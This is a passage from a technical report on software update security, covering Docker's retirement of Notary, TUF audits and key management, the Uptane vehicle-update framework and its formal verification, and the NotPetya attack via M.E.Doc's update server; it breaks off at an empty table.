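Docker said it retired the system partly because nobody maintained the original Notary software any longer, and Microsoft and others had dropped support for it. It also cited newer signing tools, including Sigstore's Cosign, which store signatures beside the image and so need no separate service. None of these reasons involves a flaw in TUF's security design. A signature stored beside an image, like an attestation, does not show that the image is the newest one, so users who switch to these tools lose some of TUF's protection.

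The oldest certificates for Docker's own official images began to expire on 8 August 2025. As they expired, downloads would fail for the few remaining users who had switched on the checks. Renewing the certificates was impractical because Docker's program stored each one the first time it saw it and never fetched a replacement, so Docker's workaround was to switch the checks off. According to van Stijn's *trust*, a change to Docker's code that added a warning, the service was failing in most cases by September. TUF's chain of root files is meant to let devices move to new keys without help, but it works only if the device's software follows the chain.

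Docker held four short planned outages in July and August 2026 to find systems that still depended on the service. It interrupted signing before signature checking so that publishers would notice first. Docker cannot re-sign other publishers' images, so those publishers have to adopt a new tool themselves.

### Flaws in the software

In August 2022, four testers from the security company X41 spent 18 working days examining TUF's specification and its main Python implementation. *Source Code Audit on The Update Framework* (Sesterhenn, Gommans and colleagues, 2022) reports one problem of medium severity and three of low severity. The medium-severity problem was that anyone following the example instructions created private key files that every user of the same computer could read. Someone who copied the example on a shared server could have exposed all their signing keys, even if they had carefully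 divided the keys among roles.

One of the minor problems let an attacker without any keys slow down updates by putting an enormous number in a metadata file. The software read the file before checking its signature, so the number could keep a computer busy for about two minutes. The other two problems were in the script TUF's developers used to check their own releases. It compared files by size and date instead of content, and it built the comparison copy from the code on GitHub without verifying that code, so an intruder's changes there would have passed the check. The developers replied that they treat GitHub as fully trusted.

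The testers also made eight recommendations on matters that did not directly affect security. One concerned an ambiguous sentence in the specification about updating the root file. A programmer who misread it could skip some checks or create an endless loop, although the Python software implemented it correctly. Overall, the testers considered the project highly mature.

### Renewing signatures and looking after keys

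The Sigstore blog post *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls expiring timestamps the most controversial part of the design. Its author thinks renewing them is worth the work for critical systems with staff on call day and night, but could not recommend it for most open-source projects. Publishers who use expiring timestamps should renew them two or three times as often as necessary and raise an alarm at every failure, so that users notice a problem only after several renewals have failed.

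Root files expire much less often, which makes the date easier to forget and the procedure less familiar. One operator who had followed a tutorial for running a private copy of Sigstore asked for help the day before its root file was due to expire. Better tools help by showing when renewal is due. The status page of a repository at Thomson Reuters (2026), produced by TUF-on-CI, shows a 60-day period in 2027 for renewing the root file before it expires. It also shows that one person's signature is enough for both the root and targets roles. If that person lost the key, nobody could sign the next root file.

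Administrators tend to keep keys together for convenience. Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* tells them to copy the keys into one folder, then renew the timestamp, snapshot and targets files with a single command. Anyone who broke into that computer while the keys were there would have the keys for all three roles, which is enough to approve a malicious file. Sigstore's five key holders are much better separated, but Sigstore has to coordinate five people.

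Petrov (2026) set up Sigstore's tools on an isolated network and still found TUF worth the effort, because the alternative was to copy new keys and service addresses to every system by hand.

PyPI's plan for recovering from the compromise of too many root keys relies on pip, the program that installs Python packages. Pip would come with a copy of the root file, so PyPI could publish a new pip with a new root file, but users would have to get it through a channel they still trusted. In November 2023 someone asked on The Update Framework's mailing list how to rebuild trust after losing root keys. Justin Cappos replied by asking what threshold they were choosing, which owners have to decide before they lose any keys.

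## Uptane: two repositories for updating vehicle fleets

PyPI and Docker serve ordinary computers, which have plenty of storage and usually know the time. A car contains dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each control a part such as the brakes, the engine or a door lock, and a bad update to one of them could kill someone. In 2015, security researchers remotely took control of a Jeep's steering, transmission and brakes. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners a USB drive with the corrected software. *Uptane*, a magazine article by Kuppusamy, DeLong and Cappos (2018), recounts the case and presumes that Chrysler could not send the update over the air.

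Uptane adapts TUF to such vehicles. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute developed it with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. They worked with regulators and with the manufacturers and suppliers responsible for 78% of the vehicles on US roads.

### Why plain TUF did not suit cars

Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues introduced the design in an earlier paper, also called *Uptane* (2016). TUF assumes that every device can download and check the metadata of all four roles, but ECUs vary widely in what they can handle. Some have an internet connection and spare memory. Others are on a cheap internal network that carries at most 20 kilobits per second, where a one-megabyte file takes nearly seven minutes, compared with about eight seconds on the faster network that typically connects the engine. Some processors can check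 only one signature in the time that others check many. ECUs also tend to lack reliable clocks, so they cannot check whether metadata has expired.

A carmaker chooses the ECUs for each model but usually buys them from suppliers, who write the software and may subcontract parts of it. The carmaker may never see the source code. TUF's delegations suit this arrangement because each supplier can sign the software for its own ECUs.

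TUF is less suited to choosing software for individual vehicles. Two cars of the same model may contain different parts, or one owner may have paid for extra features, so the carmaker must use current information to choose a combination of software for each car. People with offline keys cannot sign a new selection for every car in a fleet. A server with an online key can, but if that key is the only protection, an intruder on the server can install malicious software on every car.

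### The first design and its repairs

Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues began with the simplest adaptation, keeping TUF's single repository and adding a role called the director. A car would identify itself by its vehicle identification number, and the director would look up the car's ECUs in an inventory. The director would then sign instructions that matched each ECU's serial number with the name and hash of one image, a file containing all the software for that ECU.

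One ECU, called the Primary, would download everything and pass it on to the others, called Secondaries. A powerful Secondary would perform full verification, which included checking that the director's instructions agreed with the targets metadata. A weak one would perform partial verification and check only the director's instructions.

An attacker could disable a car with this design without stealing any keys, by interfering with messages on its internal network. For example, a Secondary with room for only one image has to overwrite its working software to receive a new version. If the attacker sends random data instead, the Secondary can detect that the image is wrong but has nothing else to run. Uptane's solution is to give the ECU enough extra storage for a second image, or at least for the parts that have changed. Version 2.1.0 of the Uptane Standard recommends that an ECU without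 this space save its old image elsewhere, perhaps on the Primary, before overwriting it.

An attacker inside the car could also show different metadata to different ECUs, causing the brakes and engine to install software from incompatible releases. To prevent this, the 2016 paper has the Primary broadcast the same metadata to all Secondaries at once. The broadcast doesn't prevent the attack if the ECUs are on separate parts of the network and the attacker can block one part. Version 2.1.0 requires only that the Primary make new metadata available to each Secondary, without specifying a broadcast.

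An attacker or a power failure can stop some ECUs from installing an update that others have installed. Uptane cannot prevent this, but it lets the carmaker detect it. Every ECU signs a report of what it has installed, and the Primary collects these reports into a vehicle version manifest and sends it to the director.

To limit freeze attacks, the designers added a time server. Each ECU would send it a random number through the Primary, and the server would sign that number together with the current time, so nobody could pass off an old answer as a new one. Uptane (2022) removed this server from version 2.0.0 of the Standard to make clear that carmakers could choose any reliable source of time. *Uptane V.2.0.0* (DeLong, 2022) presents the new version as better suited to older systems.

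Uptane's *Deployment Best Practices*, a companion to the Standard, recommends an authenticated internet time service and advises against GPS, because attackers can fake its civilian signals. An attacker who stole the time service's key could send cars the wrong time to block updates or prolong a freeze. The carmaker can recover by replacing the key in the root metadata, which makes the ECUs reset their clocks.

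### The Image and Director repositories

By 2018, the designers had moved the director into a separate repository. Uptane now has an Image repository and a Director repository, each with its own root, targets, snapshot and timestamp roles.

The Image repository is a catalogue of every approved image, and it gives all cars the same metadata. People sign its root and targets metadata with offline keys, perhaps every two weeks or once a month, and can delegate the signing of particular images to suppliers. The Director repository is an automated service that cannot delegate signing. It uses online keys to sign new metadata each time a car asks for updates, but its root keys also stay offline.

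An ECU that performs full verification accepts an image only if both repositories list it with the same name, length and hashes. The Director can therefore assign cars only images listed in the Image repository, which cannot assign images itself. This lets the carmaker change assignments within minutes, or withdraw a faulty image from use, without giving an online server the power to introduce new software.

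The Standard recommends two more fields that must match. A hardware identifier prevents the Director from sending an image to the wrong model of ECU. A release counter rises with each new version of an image, and an ECU rejects any image with a lower counter than its current image, so the Director cannot reinstate an old version. An attacker who compromises the Director cannot get around this check by signing new metadata for old firmware, as the targets role can in plain TUF, because the counter must match the one signed offline in the Image repository.

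The release counter makes it harder for the carmaker to undo a bad update. To return cars to an older image, somebody has to use the offline keys to sign the image again with a higher counter. A carmaker could avoid this work by never raising the counter, but then an intruder could also install any older version. *Deployment Best Practices* advises against that shortcut.

Uptane can also require several parties to approve an image. In a multi-role delegation, the carmaker lists several roles and how many of them must agree on the image's details. For instance, a supplier's developers and its quality team might both have to sign. If two of four roles are enough, two pairs could approve different images under the same name. The ECU then accepts the image approved by the pair that includes the role listed first.

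### One update from start to finish

Suppose a supplier fixes a fault in a brake controller. It signs metadata for the new image with its offline keys and sends the image and metadata to the carmaker. The carmaker checks that they are authentic, adds them to the Image repository, and tests the image on a few reserved vehicles. It then updates the Director's inventory database so that the Director can assign the image to every affected car. The database also records which other images the new one depends on or conflicts with.

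When a car checks for updates, each ECU produces a version report listing its serial number, the name, length and hashes of its current image, the latest time it has, and any attack it has detected. The report also includes a number that changes every time, so that nobody can reuse an old report. Each ECU signs its report with its own key, installed at manufacture or when a mechanic fits the part. The Primary combines the reports into the manifest, adds the vehicle identification number, signs the result and sends it to the Director.

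The Director checks that every ECU in its inventory appears in the manifest, with a valid signature and a number that the ECU has not used before. If an ECU is missing or its signature is invalid, the Director should drop the request. Otherwise, it works out which images the car needs, accounting for dependencies between them, and signs targets, snapshot and timestamp metadata for that car alone.

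If the car needs no updates, the Director signs a list that contains no updates but includes the vehicle's identifier. Without the identifier, an attacker could copy one car's empty list and show it to another car that did need an update. Uptane (2021) first recommended including the identifier, and version 2.0.0 made it compulsory.

The Primary now performs full verification. It obtains the time and checks the Director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets metadata in the same order as TUF. The Director's targets metadata must not contain delegations, assign two images to one ECU, or mention an ECU the car does not have. If this metadata lists nothing new, the Primary can stop there.

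Otherwise the Primary checks the same four kinds of metadata from the Image repository and follows the delegation to the supplier's list. There it must find an image with exactly the name the Director gave, and compare the length, hashes and any other fields that must match. If everything matches, the Primary downloads the image and checks its hash. Since version 2.0.0, ECUs have also had to monitor download speed, because an attacker can hold back an update by sending it extremely slowly.

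The Primary then gives the brake controller the metadata and the image. The controller repeats full verification for its own image, so it does not have to trust the Primary. A window controller with a weak processor might perform partial verification instead, checking only the signature, version number and expiry date of the Director's targets metadata. Each controller compares its image with the details in that metadata.

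The brake controller should install the image only when it is safe, for example when the car is parked. It then signs a new version report, whether or not the update worked, and the Director receives the result in the next manifest.

### What an attacker gains

The Standard assumes that attackers can intercept messages inside and outside a car. It also assumes that they can take over either repository and any keys stored on it, but not both repositories. The table combines the results of the designers' own analyses from 2016 and 2018.

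| Attacker controls | Full-verification ECU | Partial-verification ECU |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections only | Blocked or incomplete updates | Blocked or incomplete updates |
| Director's online keys | Harmful choice of genuine images | Harmful choice of genuine images |
| Director's online keys and the car's Primary | Harmful choice of genuine images | Any software |
| Director's online keys, Image repository's timestamp and snapshot keys, and a supplier's keys | Any software, on that supplier's ECUs | Any software, on that supplier's ECUs |

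An attacker with only the Director's keys can combine genuine images that do not work together, which may be enough to stop a car from working. Suppliers can reduce this risk by including metadata that stops ECUs from installing conflicting images. Under the current Standard, the attacker can also hold back updates by signing fresh lists with nothing new in them. If the attacker also blocks new root metadata, this can last until the Director's existing root metadata expires, which *Deployment Best Practices* suggests could take a year. However, the attacker cannot install malicious software, because the Primary rejects any image not in the catalogue, including images meant for weak Secondaries.

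A weak Secondary loses that protection if the attacker also captures the Primary, and will then install anything signed with the Director's stolen key. The attacker may not need to capture the Primary, since *Deployment Best Practices* warns that the key and a way to send traffic on the Secondary's part of the internal network are enough. Kuppusamy, DeLong and Cappos say that ECUs whose failure would endanger people should use full verification. The Standard recommends full verification for all Secondaries but requires only partial verification.

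Stolen supplier keys endanger even ECUs that perform full verification. To use the keys directly, an attacker also needs the Director's keys and the Image repository's timestamp and snapshot keys. *Deployment Best Practices* recommends that most carmakers keep those timestamp and snapshot keys online, so an attacker who broke into both repositories' servers would need to steal only the supplier's offline keys. The attack would affect only the ECUs that the supplier signs for.

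The thief might not have to break into either server. Kuppusamy, DeLong and Cappos describe an attacker who sends the carmaker a malicious image signed with the supplier's stolen keys. If the carmaker accepts it as a normal delivery, its own staff and servers will publish it through both repositories. Kuppusamy and his colleagues suggest that the carmaker confirm each delivery through a separate channel, such as a video call in which the supplier reads out the hashes.

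*Deployment Best Practices* suggests requiring signatures from five of eight administrators for root metadata, and from three of four keyholders for the Image repository's main targets metadata. For suppliers, it recommends requiring signatures from at least one of two keys, so that updates can continue if a supplier loses one, although this makes forgery easier. Suppliers responsible for many ECUs should use higher thresholds.

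### Recovering from stolen keys

After a break-in at the Director, the carmaker uses its offline root keys to replace the online keys. ECUs that perform full verification can receive the new keys over the air. Those that perform only the minimum partial verification do not process new root metadata, so they continue to accept the stolen key until somebody installs an image containing its replacement. *Deployment Best Practices* recommends bringing every car to a dealer, which also allows a safety inspection. A somewhat more capable ECU can avoid the problem by also checking the Director's root metadata.

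Cars may be slow to learn that the Image repository's keys have been replaced, because by default a car checks for new root metadata there only when the Director has assigned it a new image. *Deployment Best Practices* suggests that a carmaker that needs to replace the keys quickly send a dummy update that only raises a version number. An intruder on the Director could delay the replacement by telling cars that there was nothing to install. Carmakers can prevent this by having cars check the Image repository's root metadata even when there is no update.

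### Who uses Uptane

Most public statements about adoption come from companies that sell update systems. In June 2017, Texas Public Radio's *Software Protecting Future Cars Starts To Make Inroads* reported that the German company Advanced Telematic Systems (ATS) had integrated Uptane into its products. Automotive Industries' *ATS is integrating the Uptane security framework for over-the-air software updates* calls ATS the first European company to do so. ATS, now part of HERE Technologies, also wrote aktualizr, an open-source program that checks Uptane updates in the vehicle. Automotive Grade Linux, a shared software project for carmakers and suppliers, included aktualizr in 2018, according to a timeline in Uptane's *Securing Software Updates for Automobiles*.

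The American supplier Airbiquity announced that its update system, OTAmatic, included Uptane. In 2023 the company joined with BlackBerry to offer carmakers Uptane and a server for managing signing keys, according to Telematics Wire's *Airbiquity teams up with BlackBerry to safeguard OTA updates*.

The Uptane project makes larger claims. It says that several major carmakers have adopted the framework and that this will put it in millions of vehicles, but it does not name them and calls the industry "legendarily secretive". An older version of its home page predicted that more than a third of new cars on US roads would include Uptane within a few years. Outsiders cannot confirm either claim without names or figures from the carmakers.

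Karma Automotive (2024), a Californian maker of luxury cars, bought Airbiquity's technology and took over its major contracts with other carmakers. When Karma launched its own update service that July, its announcement did not mention Uptane, so the purchase alone does not show that Karma's cars use it. A product with an Uptane client may also lack Uptane's protection. The project reports that one company uses a build of aktualizr without the Uptane checks, for customers who want TUF's security without the added complexity.

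Developers building a system from the Standard also have less ready-made code than the list of products might suggest. Version 2.1.0, still the latest release, removed all mention of the project's reference implementation, which Uptane's *Changelog* (2023) calls obsolete. *An Empirical Study on the Security of the Uptane Standard* (Visalom, Antoci et al., 2025) concludes that nobody has yet created a robust open-source implementation of such a framework.

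### What Uptane leaves out

The Standard excludes physical attacks, such as tampering with an ECU outside the vehicle. This is reasonable for cars, because an attacker would have to tamper with them one at a time and most owners want their cars to be safe. The exclusion would be a much larger gap for AI chips in their owners' data centres.

Like TUF, Uptane does not protect the systems on which carmakers and suppliers write, build and package software. Uptane's *Changelog* (2021) records the addition of malware inside a trusted package to the list of exclusions. If a supplier unknowingly signs an image that contains malware, both repositories will list it and full verification will succeed. The Standard suggests combining Uptane with tools that protect the steps before signing, such as Scudo, an extension that the Uptane community has approved.

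Mechanics can also install software through a car's diagnostic port, and the Standard does not cover problems with that method, such as how the ECUs authenticate each other's messages. The carmaker may also know little about the software in replacement parts from other companies, and *Deployment Best Practices* gives no firm guidance on whether such parts should receive updates through the carmaker's Director.

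### A second Director for governments

In the basic design, the carmaker sets up both repositories. Separating them protects drivers from an intruder who takes over one, but not from a carmaker that misuses both. Uptane's first white paper, from 2021, discusses whether a third party or a car's owner could run the Director. It also discusses governments that might want to update cars in an emergency.

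Agencies such as the US Department of Transportation might require carmakers to let them send emergency routes, traffic information or maps to cars. Agencies might also want to change a car's rules of the road when it crosses a state or national border. The project knew of no specific demand for this, although other standards groups had discussed similar cases. It suggested carmakers would have to decide which delegations took priority and might need two Directors, but it did not propose a design.

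The Standard's repository map could support two Directors. Each Primary has a map, which lists the repositories that must sign for each group of images. A carmaker could assign road rules to a government Director and brake software to its own, while requiring the Image repository to sign for both. The government could then decide when to change the road rules, but it could only use files in the carmaker's catalogue. Alternatively, the map could require both Directors to sign for the same files, so either could block a change. Whoever controlled the map could switch a car from one arrangement to the other.

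## What formal verification and testing found in Uptane

Uptane's designers worked out by hand what an attacker could gain from each combination of stolen keys. Other researchers have since checked the design with formal verification tools and attacked working implementations in the laboratory. They found that some attacks need fewer stolen keys than the designers believed, and a few need none.

### How a machine checks a protocol

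A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. To check one, researchers model it in a formal language, stating what each party stores, sends and verifies. They also specify what an attacker can do and a property that must always hold. For the door lock, the property could be that its firmware version never goes down.

The standard attacker, called a Dolev-Yao attacker after the two computer scientists who described it in 1983, controls the whole network and can read, block, change or replay any message, but cannot forge a signature without the key. A program then searches for any sequence of events that would break the property. If it finds one, it lists the steps for researchers to study as a possible attack. If it shows that no such sequence exists, however long, it has proved the property for that model. It may also run out of time or memory before doing either.

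Testing runs real software instead of a model. It can expose programming mistakes that the model leaves out, but only if someone tries an attack that reveals them.

### Nine scenarios and eight properties

Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) carried out the broadest of these checks in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, which analyses version 2.1 of the Standard. They modelled a car with one Primary and two Secondaries, and concentrated on Secondaries that perform only partial verification.

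The researchers needed two programs, Tamarin and Kind 2. Tamarin specialises in cryptographic protocols, but it could not finish its search on Uptane, where one update takes at least ten steps and each depends on what earlier updates left behind. Kind 2 is a general-purpose checker that handles version numbers and dates well, but it does not model cryptography, so it reports "attacks" that would require forging a signature. The researchers therefore used Tamarin first, to find out whether an attacker could forge each kind of message, only replay it, or do neither. They then gave the attacker exactly those powers in Kind 2.

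The researchers also had to shorten the search, so they merged the Primary's nine checking steps into one and proved that this neither hid real attacks nor created false ones. For four optional security features, they had Kind 2 look for the smallest set whose omission would let an attack succeed. This took 72 runs, instead of the 1,152 needed to check every combination of features separately.

The 72 runs paired eight properties with nine scenarios. One scenario has no attacker. In a series of others, the attacker first controls the connections outside the car, then also its internal network, and then gains the Director's keys and the Image repository's keys in stages. Another attacker controls the outside connections and has the Primary's signing key, and another controls the supply chain. The table gives the results for three attackers when the carmaker uses all four optional features.

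| Attack | Outside connections only | Also the car's internal network | Also the Director's keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Replay of an old vehicle manifest | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Rollback | Ruled out | No answer | Possible |
| Arbitrary software | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| Forged vehicle manifest | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
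| Instructions to install incompatible images | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| Different releases for different ECUs | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Software for the wrong hardware | Ruled out | No answer | Possible |

Adding the Image repository's keys did not change any result in the last column, because partial verification ignores that repository's metadata.

Lorch and colleagues count 11 attacks, five known and six new. The known attacks are the last three in the table and two ways of forging a manifest. One forgery works if the Director does not check the manifest's signatures, and the other works if the attacker has the Primary's key.

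Three of the six new findings are that an attacker needs fewer capabilities than previously thought to carry out known attacks, namely freezing updates, rolling them back and installing arbitrary software. The last of these is arguably not new, since Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* had already warned of it. The other three findings are two ways to replay a manifest and a rollback attack that works only if the carmaker leaves out two optional features.

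### A manifest that arrives late

Suppose a car sends the Director a manifest in January saying that its brake controller runs version 3. An attacker on the connection intercepts the manifest and keeps it. By March the car has reached version 5. When it next checks for updates, the attacker blocks the new manifest and delivers the one from January.

The January manifest passes the Director's checks. Its signatures are genuine, its ECU identifiers are correct, and the Director has not seen its one-time number before, because the manifest had never arrived. The one-time number stops an attacker from using a manifest twice, but it does not stop late delivery. The Director then chooses updates based on software the car no longer runs, and may assign the wrong images.

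The researchers then changed the model so that nobody could interfere with the connection to the Director, and ran the search again. Kind 2 found a similar attack inside the car. The attacker holds back one Secondary's version report and inserts it during a later update. The Primary does not verify these reports before it signs the manifest, so the Director receives a correctly signed manifest that combines reports from different times.

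Lorch and colleagues reported both attacks to the standards body and say that version 2.1 addresses them. Uptane's deployment guide for that version has a section on avoiding replay attacks against the Director. But according to Uptane's list of changes, version 2.1 only recommends that the Director check the time in each ECU's report, which the Standard previously required. A carmaker that skips the check loses one way of noticing that a report is two months old.

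### A freeze that needs no keys

The earlier analysis by Uptane's designers implied that an attacker needed the Director's keys and some of the Image repository's keys to freeze a partial-verification Secondary. Lorch and colleagues found a way to do it without any keys. The attacker blocks the messages that tell the ECU the current time, or replaces them with garbage, and replays the metadata the ECU last accepted. The ECU accepts it again because the signatures are valid, the version number is no lower than before, and the expiry date still seems to be in the future, since the ECU's clock has not moved.

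Whether this works depends on how a programmer interprets the Standard, which recommends that an ECU abandon an update if the metadata or image fails a check but does not specify what to do if the time is missing or invalid. The deployment guide is contradictory, since one passage instructs the Primary to continue with the old time and another instructs all ECUs to stop.

Stopping is the safer choice. It lets anyone who can block time messages also block updates, but an attacker on the network can block updates anyway, and an ECU that stops can at least report a fault. AI chips would need a clear rule about when to stop, because a data centre operator controls the network around its chips.

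When the paper appeared in 2024, the standards body was still discussing the freeze in a public issue on GitHub. Uptane formally adopts changes to the Standard only when it releases a new version. The latest is version 2.1.0, from June 2023, so the Standard still has no official correction.

### Two omissions that are dangerous together

The rollback attack shows why the researchers examined optional features in combination. A carmaker might change a metadata file without raising its version number, and also leave release counters out of the targets metadata, so that an ECU can switch freely between two images the carmaker considers equivalent.

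An attacker without any keys can hold the ECU's clock still, as in the freeze, and wait until somebody discovers a flaw in an older image. The attacker then replays the metadata for that image, followed by the image. The metadata's version number is the same as the current one, and there is no release counter to compare, so the ECU installs the flawed software. Either feature would have stopped the attack. A carmaker that considered them one at a time could conclude that each was safe to drop.

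### An earlier proof and two sets of tests

*Formally Verifying the Security and Privacy of an Adopted Standard for Software-Update* (Boureanu, 2024) analyses version 2.0 of Uptane using only Tamarin. It checks seven properties against five levels of attacker, each able to take over more of the system. The properties cover privacy and whether different parts of the system agree with each other, neither of which Lorch and colleagues examined. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that Boureanu found several flaws and disclosed them to the Uptane Alliance.

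Even on servers with 400 GB of memory, some of her proofs took more than 20 hours or never finished. The combined method averaged less than eight minutes per proof on a computer with 16 GB. She also modeled attackers as taking over whole components, so her analysis could not separate the effects of stealing individual keys.

Kirk, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A formal framework for security testing of automotive over-the-air update systems*, used a model to generate tests, which they ran on Uptane's now obsolete reference implementation. Two Raspberry Pi computers acted as the ECUs and a laptop as the server. The model produced 23 tests:

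- 18 for eavesdropping
- one for blocking messages
- two for falsely telling the car that it was up to date
- two for installing a malicious image with stolen keys

The researchers then removed the expiry checks from the model, which produced two more tests, both for freeze attacks. If these attacks had worked on the real code, they would have shown that its programmers had forgotten the checks. Both attacks failed, as did the false "up to date" message, which the code handled differently from the model.

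Eavesdropping, blocking and the attack with stolen keys all worked, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that Uptane is vulnerable to them. But none of them violates Uptane's guarantees. Those guarantees don't include secrecy or uninterrupted updates, and they rest on the assumption that no attacker can replace metadata from both repositories, as the attack with stolen keys did. The model also covered only one update cycle and left out the time server, so it could not have revealed the late manifest, which spans several cycles, or the freeze that relies on blocking the time.

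In *Systematic threat assessment and security testing of automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates* (2022), Mahmood, Nguyen and Shaikh of Coventry University tested the same reference implementation without a formal model. They used a threat-modelling tool to list 53 threats and drew attack trees for some of them and for other known attacks. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps needed to reach it. Their own software turned the trees into 15 tests.

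The code resisted eight attacks, including a rollback, a mix-and-match attack and the takeover of either repository alone with its keys. Seven other attacks succeeded. The researchers downloaded firmware without logging in, read unencrypted traffic, and disabled four components by flooding them with requests. They also installed malicious firmware using the keys to both repositories.

One of the flooding attacks exposed a fault that matters for the freeze. When the time server stopped responding, the Primary waited indefinitely instead of continuing with the old time or abandoning the update, because the programmers had not set a time limit. A model of the Standard would not reveal this, since the fault was in the code. But attack trees contain only attacks somebody has already thought of, and these tests concentrated on the servers instead of the car's internal network.

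### UniSUF, a rival design

The Unified Software Update Framework (UniSUF) is another design for updating vehicles. Hagen and colleagues, from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, analysed it with ProVerif, a program similar to Tamarin. One of them had helped to design UniSUF.

UniSUF uses a central Producer instead of two repositories that check each other. The Producer builds a signed package for one vehicle, containing encrypted instructions and the keys needed to download and install the software. The software is kept in a separate store, signed by its supplier, then encrypted and signed again. Unlike Uptane, UniSUF therefore aims to keep the software secret. Its other goals are to ensure that software is authentic, nobody can return a car to an old version, steps happen in the right order, and every update eventually ends.

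The researchers conclude that UniSUF meets its goals, but they start from much more favourable assumptions than Lorch and colleagues. They assume that every party knows the correct time, that message delays are limited, and that all but one of the links are secure. They also assume that each party's private key stays secret and that the car trusts a root certificate installed in advance. The model has one supplier and a car with one ECU. ProVerif did not prove that updates always end, so the researchers argued for this separately.

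These assumptions exclude the attacks that caused Uptane the most trouble. An attacker cannot freeze a car by blocking its time messages if messages always arrive and every clock is right, and an analysis that assumes no key is ever stolen cannot show how much damage a stolen key would do. The proof therefore shows that UniSUF works while its keys and connections are sound, but it is not evidence that UniSUF is more resilient than Uptane.

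### From a model to a working system

A proof about a specification can show that its rules, if followed exactly, prevent a particular attack by a particular attacker. This is useful because a flaw in the rules would affect every product that follows them, and it is cheaper to fix before millions of devices are in use. But the proof covers only what the researchers modeled. Lorch and colleagues left out delegations, so their proofs do not cover suppliers signing for their own ECUs. To get results from Tamarin, they also sometimes allowed each step to happen only once or twice, so they could have missed a forgery that needed more repetitions. "Ruled out" in the table is therefore a slightly weaker claim than it sounds.

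Programmers may also build something different from the specification. Lorch and colleagues report that the version of Uptane in Automotive Grade Linux omits parts of the metadata checks, so a proof that relies on those checks does not apply to it. Researchers can also verify the code itself. Hagen and colleagues describe a 2021 project in which Mukherjee and others checked security properties of the code for an Uptane client. The client ran in a protected area of a Raspberry Pi's processor, isolated from the main operating system. The researchers assumed that the protected area and the update server were trustworthy, so they could not show what would happen if someone broke into either.

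These models also assume perfect cryptography, so they would not detect a faulty key generator like the one that weakened Tor's directory keys in 2008, or a chip that leaks its key to someone with the right equipment.

A protocol cannot check whether the people who sign an update should have approved it. When Lorch and colleagues gave the attacker control of what suppliers and carmakers fed into the repositories, seven of the eight properties failed. The eighth, protection against replaying old manifests, held because this attacker had no access to the connection between the car and the Director.

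## NotPetya, 2017: a hijacked update server

In 2017, attackers took over the update server for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used it to spread destructive malware called NotPetya. Investigators recovered the tampered program and some of the server's logs, enough evidence to work out what TUF would have changed.

The Ukrainian company Intellect Service made M.E.Doc, software that businesses used to send tax information to the government. According to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*, 80% of Ukrainian businesses had it. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed NotPetya on the Russian military, as Axios reported in *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Moscow denied it, according to *UK and US blame Russia for 'malicious' NotPetya cyber-attack*. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of Russian military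 intelligence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) describes the attack in detail, but its claims are allegations.

### Three tampered updates

The security company ESET examined every M.E.Doc update from 2017 and reported in *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) that at least three contained a backdoor, hidden code that lets an outsider control a computer. Those updates came out on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, though US prosecutors date the last one to 21 June. Intellect Service released 11 updates without the backdoor between the first and last of these.

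In an earlier attack, on 18 May, attackers used M.E.Doc to spread XData, which encrypted victims' files, but it infected relatively few computers. ESET suggests that one of the clean updates, released the day before, took the attackers by surprise and had already removed the backdoor from most customers' machines.

The attackers had altered a single module, adding their code to the function that checked for new versions. The code collected the official registration number of every organisation whose accounts were on the computer, so the attackers could identify the organisations they had reached. It also took email passwords. Every two minutes it contacted M.E.Doc's own update server, hiding the stolen data in what looked like a routine update request, and checked the reply for commands. The commands could copy files from the computer or install and run new programs.

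### Three hours on 27 June

Two of Cisco's incident specialists reached Ukraine on 29 June, and Intellect Service gave them its logs and code. They found a hidden control page, dated 31 May, that someone had placed on the server. They also found that someone had used an administrator's stolen password to take full control of the server at 8:59 UTC on 27 June, just before noon in Kyiv.

By 9:12 the attackers were changing the web server's settings so that it forwarded all update traffic to another computer, which US prosecutors say was in France. The forwarding lasted until 12:31. Two minutes later the attackers restored the original settings, and that evening they wiped the French computer. Cisco Talos saw no new organisations infected outside those hours. It found traces of the same forwarding on 22 June, but had no logs for April or May.

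ESET and Cisco Talos both concluded that the attackers sent NotPetya as a command to the backdoor, rather than as an M.E.Doc update. Customers had installed the backdoor days earlier. NotPetya encrypted the victim's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but the demand was a pretence, because the attackers had no way to decrypt the files.

### What the updater checked

M.E.Doc's updater apparently did not check who had made an update. MalwareTips' *Ukrainian Police Seize Servers From Where NotPetya Outbreak First Spread*, a copy of a news report, says the updater used neither encrypted connections nor signed files. Venafi's *NotPetya fallout server attacks backdoors and security oversights* quotes the company's security strategist, who said the program did not use certificates to identify servers. Venafi sells products for managing such certificates, so it had an interest in that diagnosis.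 CNCF's *NotPetya*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, conflicts with the news report because it lists update-signing keys among the things the attackers seem to have compromised. Neither ESET nor Cisco Talos mentions signatures.

The server was also badly maintained and ran an old file-transfer program with publicly known flaws. In *Nyetya Malware & MeDoc Connection*, Rascagneres and Maynor (2017) judged that breaking in would have been trivial by several routes.

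Encrypted connections alone would not have stopped the attack, because customers' computers were connecting to the genuine server. It could have presented its own certificate and then delivered whatever the attackers supplied. Signed updates would have made the attack much harder, although a single chain of trust can also fail. The spying program Flame had already hijacked Windows' update system, as Tom's Hardware recalled in *Backdoored Automatic Updates Amplify NotPetya's Destruction*, using a forged Microsoft certificate.

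### The same attack against TUF

Suppose Intellect Service had used TUF, with its root and targets keys offline and its snapshot and timestamp keys on the update server. Suppose also that the attackers could change anything on that server but could not influence what the developers signed.

| What the attackers did | Result with TUF |
|---|---|
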